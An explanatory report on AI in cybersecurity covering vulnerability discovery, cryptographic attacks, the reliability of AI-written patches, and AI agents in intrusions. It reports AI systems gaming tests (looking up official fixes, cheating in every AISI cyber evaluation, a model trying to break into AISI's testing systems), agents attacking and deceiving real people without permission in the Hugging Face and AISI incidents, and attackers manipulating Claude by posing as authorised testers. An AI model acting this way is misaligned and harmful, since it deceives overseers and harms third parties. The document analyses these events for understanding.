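Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, searched ordinary software for flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's existing fuzzing had missed it. By August 2025, Google had listed 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found and reproduced by itself. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it.

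### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw allowed anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD to crash it.

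Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its May update gives these results:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Possible flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those 1,752, real flaws | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those 1,752, real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4%) |

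Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a small part. They tried to reproduce each reported flaw and reassessed its severity. The model had reported 165 flaws that did not exist and overrated the severity of 493 real ones. Severity errors were more common, which makes sense because a test can confirm that a flaw exists but not how severe it is.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 flaws to estimate that the scan had found "nearly 3,900" high or critical flaws (6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870). By then, it had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the open-source programs, and they had patched 75 of them.

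### Does the sample represent the rest?

If the 1,752 checked flaws were a random sample, chance would change the estimate by at most about 140 in either direction, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose them. The firms may have begun with the clearest reports, in which case the remaining ones would be less reliable. They may also have begun with the most important projects, where earlier reviewers had already removed the obvious flaws. The total depends on what share of the 4,450 unchecked flaws turn out to be serious:

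| Serious share of the unchecked flaws | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2,870 |
| 50% | 3,320 |
| 62.4% | 3,870 |
| 70% | 4,210 |

Even if none of the unchecked flaws were serious, the 1,094 confirmed ones would remain. The estimate leaves out the 16,817 possible flaws that the model rated medium or low. If the firms rated 5% of these as serious instead, the total would increase by about 840. A total of several thousand serious flaws is therefore plausible, but "nearly 3,900" is more precise than the evidence allows.

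These figures cover the first weeks of the project, and Anthropic expected them to rise as it continued scanning. They don't include the more than 10,000 high or critical flaws that the project's partners, about 50 organisations, had together found in their own software. That total has no published breakdown like the one for open-source projects, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws people had checked. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

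### What developers and outsiders found

According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the model's success. Its fixes are also stronger evidence than a model's rating, because its engineers considered the problems worth changing their code for. The fixes do not show that an attacker could have exploited every flaw.

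The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used AI to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the AI's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Many software maintainers receive AI-written vulnerability reports that nobody has checked. A model can describe a nonexistent flaw as convincingly as a real one, and the maintainer still has to investigate it. At half an hour each, 20 worthless reports a week would take a volunteer ten hours. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers receive many poor reports, and some asked it to send even its confirmed findings more slowly. Others preferred to receive findings immediately, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 that it had not checked.

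People with little expertise can also find real flaws with AI. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter without coding experience, describes finding one in six hours using two free AI models. One model suggested looking at add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Otto chose WPIDE, a file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 active installations. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site. An outside security company validated the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

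One success shows that someone can find a real flaw without a restricted model or professional training. It doesn't show how often beginners succeed, partly because a reporter who had found nothing might not have written the article. Attackers can use the same tools, and two teams can find the same flaw independently, as Google and Anthropic did with the 18-year-old firmware flaw in EDK II.

### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

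Encryption can fail because of a programming mistake. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The underlying mathematics was sound, so a patch could fix the problem.

A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to fix than a coding error because it affects every correct implementation. Developers may have to use longer keys or replace the method everywhere. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented two such results, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened form of the AES cipher.

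### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could break today's common signature schemes if they became powerful enough. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a NIST selection process, but nobody had deployed it.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a rotated copy of a known grid, and anyone who can work out the rotation can recover the private key. An automorphism is a movement that leaves a grid looking the same, such as a quarter turn of squared paper. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism in HAWK's grid could use it to attack the scheme, and Mythos Preview found one.

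The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several AI agents read the literature, tested ideas and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert on lattices and mainly helped them organise the project.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an assessment by an independent cryptographer, reports that the new attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK that its designers published as a challenge. If the new attack takes three hours, the older one would take about 23,000 years on the same computer, assuming each operation takes equally long.

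The attack remains impractical for larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's original strength but remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. The attack does not affect NIST's other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. It also does not affect homomorphic encryption, because that usually depends on different lattice problems.

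According to the independent assessment, the attack mostly combines known tools. Human experts could have found it, which suggests that other schemes with few reviewers may have similar weaknesses.

### A weakened form of AES

AES is the standard cipher for encrypting disks and network traffic. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version Anthropic studied uses 10. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

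Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, or about 4 × 10³¹, which is impossible to obtain in practice. The full ten-round cipher remains unbroken, so organizations such as hospitals do not have to re-encrypt their disks.

At first the model stopped early and reported that there was nothing easy to find in AES. It continued after a researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas, and developed the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

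The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can choose a test key and see whether the program recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so its speed can only be calculated. According to the independent assessment, it is doubtful that the full gain would remain if someone worked out every detail.

### RSA with 1024-bit keys

RSA is an older and very common method for encryption and signatures. Its public key contains a large number, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but factoring the product to recover them takes enormous computation.

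Google DeepMind's work, published on 6 November 2026, mainly concerns forging signatures without factoring the key. Suppose the public number is 33 and the private exponent is 7. To sign a message, a device raises it to the seventh power and takes the remainder after division by 33. The signature of 2 is 29, because 2⁷ = 128 = 3 × 33 + 29, and the signature of 7 is 28. The product of the two signatures, 29 × 28 = 812, leaves a remainder of 20, which is the correct signature of 2 × 7 = 14. An attacker who persuades a device to sign 2 and 7 can therefore forge a signature for 14.

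Standards prevent this simple trick with padding, fixed data that the device adds to each message before signing. The product of two padded messages almost never has the right padding. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that this protection disappears if the attacker controls about half or more of the padded block. Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) gives the threshold for one common format as 65 of 128 bytes.

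The work consists of one measured result and two theoretical estimates. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

| Task | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a signature when the attacker controls enough of the block | 391 core-years, down from 1,380 | Measured with a simulated signing device |
| Forge a signature when the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash | About 1,600 times better than the previous method | Estimated |
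| Factor each further key after shared preparation | About 30 times cheaper than with earlier bulk methods | Estimated; nobody has implemented the method |

Two AI agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code for the measured attack and corrected their own errors. Cryptographers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria worked with DeepMind on the project. Computing time fell from 1,380 to 391 core-years, mainly through faster code and better organisation, without a new way to break RSA. The computation took 3.2 days, compared with five months for the earlier experiment, but much of the difference came from using up to 300,000 cores.

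The attacker also needs the signing device to answer about 4 billion requests. The attack does not apply if the device computes each message's hash itself. A successful attacker can forge signatures but does not learn the private key. Factoring the key directly would still take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years.

NIST already advises against creating signatures with 1024-bit keys, so the results mostly affect old equipment. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. With the best published methods, factoring a 2048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit key, so a 30-fold reduction would make little difference. The same reasoning applies to the 896-bit number that an Anthropic researcher factored with Claude's help in September (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored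 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

The published results did not break the encryption in current systems, but a more recent discovery may. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

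The companies have not named the affected methods or published the attacks. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

Others have tried to work out which methods are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes an analysis by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use to set up encrypted connections. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had called one of these curves broken. Cryptographers also call a method "broken" when an attack on it is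 faster than expected but still impractical, so the danger could be small even if the source is right.

Outsiders cannot check this until the companies or the government publish more. If the weakness is in the method for setting up connections, a hospital's stored files may be safe while its network traffic is at risk. An attacker could record encrypted patient data today and read it once a practical attack exists, so an early change would help most with data that must stay secret for decades.

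## Fixing flaws faster than they are exploited

Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the people running the software install it. AI now finds flaws faster than many developers can fix them. It can also write patches, but many of these block a known attack without fixing the underlying flaw.

### From report to installation

Suppose a researcher uses AI to find the overflow in the hospital's scan viewer, where an image of 300 by 220 pixels makes the program reserve too little memory. The repair might go like this:

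| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report | The researcher privately sends the developers an explanation and a test file |
| 5 | Triage | The developers repeat the crash, check for duplicate reports and rate the severity |
| 15 | Fix | A developer changes the code |
| 25 | Test | The developers check that the flaw is gone and everything else still works |
| 30 | Release | They publish the new version and a warning |
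| 60 | Installation | The hospital installs the new version after checking it with its own equipment |
| 75 | Full disclosure | The researcher publishes the technical details |

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw delays publishing it to give users time to update. By convention, as Anthropic describes it, the finder publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Without a limit on the delay, a developer could leave the flaw open for years while someone else finds and exploits it.

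### The backlog at Project Glasswing

By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Project Glasswing had reported to them. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The company gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

- Most of the 90-day period was still to come.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without a public warning, so Anthropic probably missed some patches.
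- Maintainers already had too much work, and the new reports added to it.

On average, a serious flaw from the project took two weeks to patch. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

Companies can fix their own code faster because they don't depend on volunteers. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that count does not separate serious flaws from minor ones.

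Maintainers also make more progress when reports come with help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an initiative that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started in June 2026. Engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and help write the fixes. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), maintainers had accepted 37 of 64 proposed code changes and closed 19 of 51 reported issues with a fix. Some of the accepted changes added tests or features, so these figures are not directly comparable with Glasswing's.

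TechSpot (2026) reports that each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs, after several years at about 500. Users therefore have more reason to install every release promptly.

### Why a patch can pass its test and still fail

The faulty part of the scan viewer might look like this:

```
size = width * height      # size can only count up to 65,535
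buffer = reserve(size)
copy(image, buffer)
```

For the researcher's test file, `size` should be 66,000 but becomes 464. Consider three possible patches:

```
Patch A: after calculating size, add
         if size < 1000: reject the file

Patch B: before calculating size, add
         if width > 255 or height > 255: reject the file

Patch C: let size count up to about 4.3 billion
```

Patch C removes the cause. If the file format stores the width and height in two bytes each, neither can exceed 65,535, so their product always fits.

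| Image | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 220, the reported crash | Rejected | Rejected | Opens |
| 300 × 230, a similar image | Overwrites memory | Rejected | Opens |
| 400 × 100, which always worked | Opens | Rejected | Opens |
| 20 × 20, which always worked | Rejected | Opens | Opens |

All three patches stop the reported crash, and they also pass the project's existing tests if those tests open only a 200 × 200 image. But patch A leaves the hospital open to attack, and patch B stops doctors from opening many valid scans.

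AI systems have made both kinds of mistake in real software. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's attempt to fix a crash in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The crash occurred in the part of mruby that runs programs, but the cause was a bug in the compiler, which translates programs into simpler instructions. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. Other commands could still trigger the flaw, and some inputs that did not crash gave wrong results.

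Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example of a patch that breaks valid behaviour. A function in PHP, a programming language for websites, lists the numbers between two values, and it crashed when one value had an unexpected type. A patch that rejects every unusual combination of types stops the crash, but it also rejects a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept.

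### The FLAWED study

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested AI-written patches for six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Each fix required changes in several files, functions or paths through the code.

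The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in versions for approved security work. They wrote a patch in one attempt, revised it with the help of a checking program, or explored freely. The prompts also varied, and some contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour.

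The models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
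| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of patches to succeed. With only correct guidance, 31% did, and with wrong guidance, 15% did.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous function without removing the danger. Hoodlet told eSecurity Planet, in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, that about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause. This may instead be 17% of all patches, since removing a third of 26% leaves about 17%.

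The test covered six difficult flaws, so it cannot be used to judge how AI performs on routine repairs, and results varied widely from flaw to flaw. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed, so some grades may be wrong. After publication, critics said the test's cost limits and default tool settings may have reduced the models' performance. Anthropic replied to 1Password that AI systems should check patches by running the code and that experts should make the final decision.

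### How graders can mislead

Many benchmarks for AI patching mainly check whether the reported crash has stopped. Le and colleagues added the tests that the original developers wrote for their fixes of 112 past bugs from 84 projects.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

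About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Some of these may be secure but not behave as the developers wanted, so the failure rate does not measure how many patches left a flaw open.

The test set-up can also change a score without any change in the model. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the programs raised the share of crashes it stopped in C and C++ code from 72% to 92%. In a separate trial, an agent with web access looked up the official fix and then passed every test. Errors can also lower a score, as when one agent wrote a correct fix but failed because it had edited a test file that the grader also needed to change.

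*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests asking vendors of patching tools whether a tool's score includes the maintainers' tests and whether the AI had access to the internet or the project's history.

Shen and colleagues' PatchBench tests newer models and reduces the chance that they repeat a memorized fix. On an older benchmark, an average of 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the original developers' fixes, so PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrites the surrounding code. It includes only flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, which makes them harder to trace.

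The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the 213 reported crashes. Only 81.7% of its patches also stopped similar inputs from crashing the program, and 59.2% passed all the checks, including those for normal behaviour. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and larger budgets helped little.

Newer models generally do better. With the same software around the model, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. These tests do not include GPT-6 models, so current failure rates may be lower.

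### Nearly 1,000 Linux flaws

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, seems to contradict these results. In one $1.2 million run, OpenAI's system generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

OpenAI's system first narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the Linux kernel's code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). It found 1,724 flaws, tested exploits on isolated machines and drafted patches. People then checked every exploit and patch. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), OpenAI reported the flaws to maintainers with proposed fixes.

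| Work | Tasks | Human review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Six recent flaws with complex fixes | People reviewed disagreements between AI graders | 26% clean fixes |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past bugs in many projects | None of the individual patches; developers had written the tests | Up to 60.7% passed the developers' tests |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 altered flaws with hard-to-trace causes | None of the individual patches; researchers had prepared correct fixes for comparison | Up to 59.2% solved |
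| OpenAI | Flaws that its own system had found in Linux | People checked every patch | 948 patches generated |

The first three results are success rates for patches that no expert has corrected. OpenAI's result is a count of patches and does not include how many drafts failed or how many patches maintainers accepted. Experts who reject bad drafts can produce good patches even with an unreliable model. At a success rate of 26%, four independent attempts would include at least one good patch about 70% of the time, but someone would have to identify the good one.

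It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model, because reports disagree on which one OpenAI used. Slashdot reports GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET reports GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. If OpenNET is right, OpenAI used models of about the same generation as those in the tests by 1Password and by Shen and colleagues, so human review and the choice of tasks probably mattered more than the model.

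A third of the flaws were also under public discussion already, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Patching them is still useful, since attackers could have read the same discussions.

### What a patch tells attackers

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. In the scan viewer, patch C changes only how `size` is stored, so the attacker can guess that large images trigger the flaw. The attacker no longer has to search the whole program, and anyone who has not installed the patch is still vulnerable.

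AI makes it faster to turn known flaws into exploits. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in November, in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, that Google had found an AI tool that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them. The tool's existence does not show how often it succeeds, but Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model can also turn publicly known flaws into exploits.

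Suppose the hospital installs each patch 14 days after its release. If attackers need 10 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts that to 1 day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days, even though its staff are no slower than before.

Keeping a patch secret is rarely a solution, because users need the new version to protect themselves. In open-source projects, the changed code may even be public before the release.

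### When word leaks early

Suppose news of the scan viewer's flaw leaks on day 10, before the developers have written a fix. They can no longer wait until day 30, so they finish a patch in two days and release it with little testing. A mistake like patch B then becomes more likely.

Until the patch arrives, the hospital could protect itself by refusing to open scans from outside. But it would have to weigh the risk of an attack against the harm to patients whose scans come from other hospitals.

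If nobody reports an attack in the following week, users may have patched quickly, the flaw may be hard to exploit, or victims may not have noticed yet.

### Ways to close the gap

Automatic updates shorten the last step, which developers cannot complete for their users. However, automatic updates can also spread a bad patch. If patch B reached every hospital overnight, doctors everywhere would lose access to valid scans. A developer can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first and pausing if problems appear. Hospitals may still need to test updates to medical equipment by hand.

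Staged disclosure means giving different people information about a flaw at different times. Developers might warn operators of critical systems before releasing a patch to the public, then publish the technical details weeks later. This helps those operators prepare, but every additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it. Once the patch is public, attackers can also study it to learn about the flaw, even if the technical details are still withheld.

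Paying maintainers addresses the shortage of people who can check reports and patches. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process bug reports. The Linux kernel's security team has funding for a full-time developer and asks people who report flaws to include a first attempt at a patch. Money can give experienced maintainers more time, though it cannot immediately replace years of experience with a program. Of the remedies that work quickly, paying maintainers seems best suited to the backlog that Glasswing exposed.

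Memory-safe languages such as Rust can prevent whole groups of flaws. If the scan viewer were written in ordinary Rust code, an attempt to write past the reserved memory would normally stop the program instead of changing neighbouring data. An attacker could still crash the viewer. Rust also doesn't prevent flaws such as a missing permission check that lets a billing clerk open a cardiology note. Of Le and colleagues' 112 bugs, 25 were in Rust projects. Rewriting old software takes years and can introduce new mistakes, so these languages help most with new code and with parts that read files from outsiders.

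Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the scan viewer, the specification might require that

reserved memory ≥ width × height

whenever the program copies an image. Patch A would fail because a 300 × 230 image breaks this rule. Patch B would pass, because it never copies an image that is too large. Only a second rule, that every valid image must open, would rule it out. A proof is therefore only as good as its specification, and writing a complete one for a browser or an operating system is far harder than for a small file reader.

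## AI in live attacks and in defending networks

An exploit gives an intruder a way into a single program. To steal a hospital's patient notes, the intruder also has to find the right machines, gain access to them and copy the data before anyone intervenes. AI agents have carried out each of these steps, in tests or on real networks. They are weakest at avoiding detection, so defenders still have a chance to stop them.

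### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | At the hospital | Where AI has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out which machines face the internet | A spying campaign reported in November 2025 |
| Initial access | Log in with a stolen password or exploit a public server | The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face |
| Gaining rights | Turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | Hugging Face, and laboratory tests on an operating system |
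| Moving through the network | Get from a clerk's computer to the records server | Hugging Face, and simulated company networks |
| Reaching the goal | Copy the notes, or lock them and demand a ransom | Hugging Face, where agents copied private data |
| Avoiding detection | Look like ordinary staff throughout | About half the attempts in one company's tests |

An agent that is good at every stage of an attack can still often fail to complete it. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, it completes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Tests of whole attacks are therefore more informative than tests of single skills.

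### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The AI agent starts with access to one part of the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

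A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, because a gap of 6 to 3 could easily arise by chance.

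By July 2026, four publicly released models had completed "The Last Ones", and the best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts. That figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested a newer model jointly with AISI.

These networks are easier to attack than a well-run hospital's. They have no defenders or defensive software, an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the goal. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, an otherwise perfect agent would finish 52% of the time (0.98³²). At 10% per step, it would finish 3% of the time. The results therefore apply most directly to small, weakly defended networks that an intruder has already entered.

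Cheating by models also makes the scores harder to interpret. In a July 2026 post, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a model that, given a task AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Both completed almost all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limit.

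### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark whose answers OpenAI's agents looked for at Hugging Face. It gives an agent a real flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn these into an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret value. The study also used AI judges to check that the agent had exploited the intended flaw.

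With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. They retrieved the secret more often, 226 and 210 times respectively, because they sometimes found and exploited a flaw other than the intended one. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences turned on, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
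|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71% of Mythos Preview's. This supports keeping old protections in place even though none is complete.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets in exploiting a flaw, even if it fails to take full control. It uses 41 known flaws in V8 and defines 16 capabilities, from running the faulty code to taking control of the program. Lee and Brumley kept V8's normal defences on and gave the agent the official patch, which an attacker would also have after a release. Mythos Preview took full control with 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight public models to take full control, with one flaw and the help of OpenAI's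 own coding software. The other public models could often trigger a flaw but did not reliably get past the barrier that confines V8's memory.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on these results. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last three come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, an outside security company. Both tested what the models could do without the normal safeguards blocking them.

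| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, revised version | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The perfect score overstates Astra's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. Its 39% score on flaws disclosed after its training is a better guide to how it would handle a new patch, though the original test also gives credit for partial progress. The revised ExploitGym has fewer tasks and no two-hour limit, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

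OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system through flaws that nobody had reported. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a test version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours.

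Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 assisting agents at its highest effort setting, and the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser case, Astra took over only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, with the outer barrier turned off.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

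A developer cannot ban people from misusing a model whose weights anyone can download. Defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare.

AISI compared GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks and almost seven months before it on cyber ranges. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

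In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CAISI and AISI tested before its weights became public. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On average, it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on exploits. It did not take full control using any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights.

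A gap of a few months is short for a hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years. The estimate is based on a few models, and AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the recent jump in closed ones.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company with authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to an attack. Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. For example, it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work,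 so people had to check its results.

The percentage measures the AI's share of the activity, not how much it contributed to success. If a person spends ten minutes choosing a target and the AI spends ten hours scanning it, the AI has done 98% of the work by time, even though the person decided whom to attack.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, no person chose the victim or directed the attack.

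AISI discovered a similar incident less than two weeks later. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters. RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that they tried to deceive real people.

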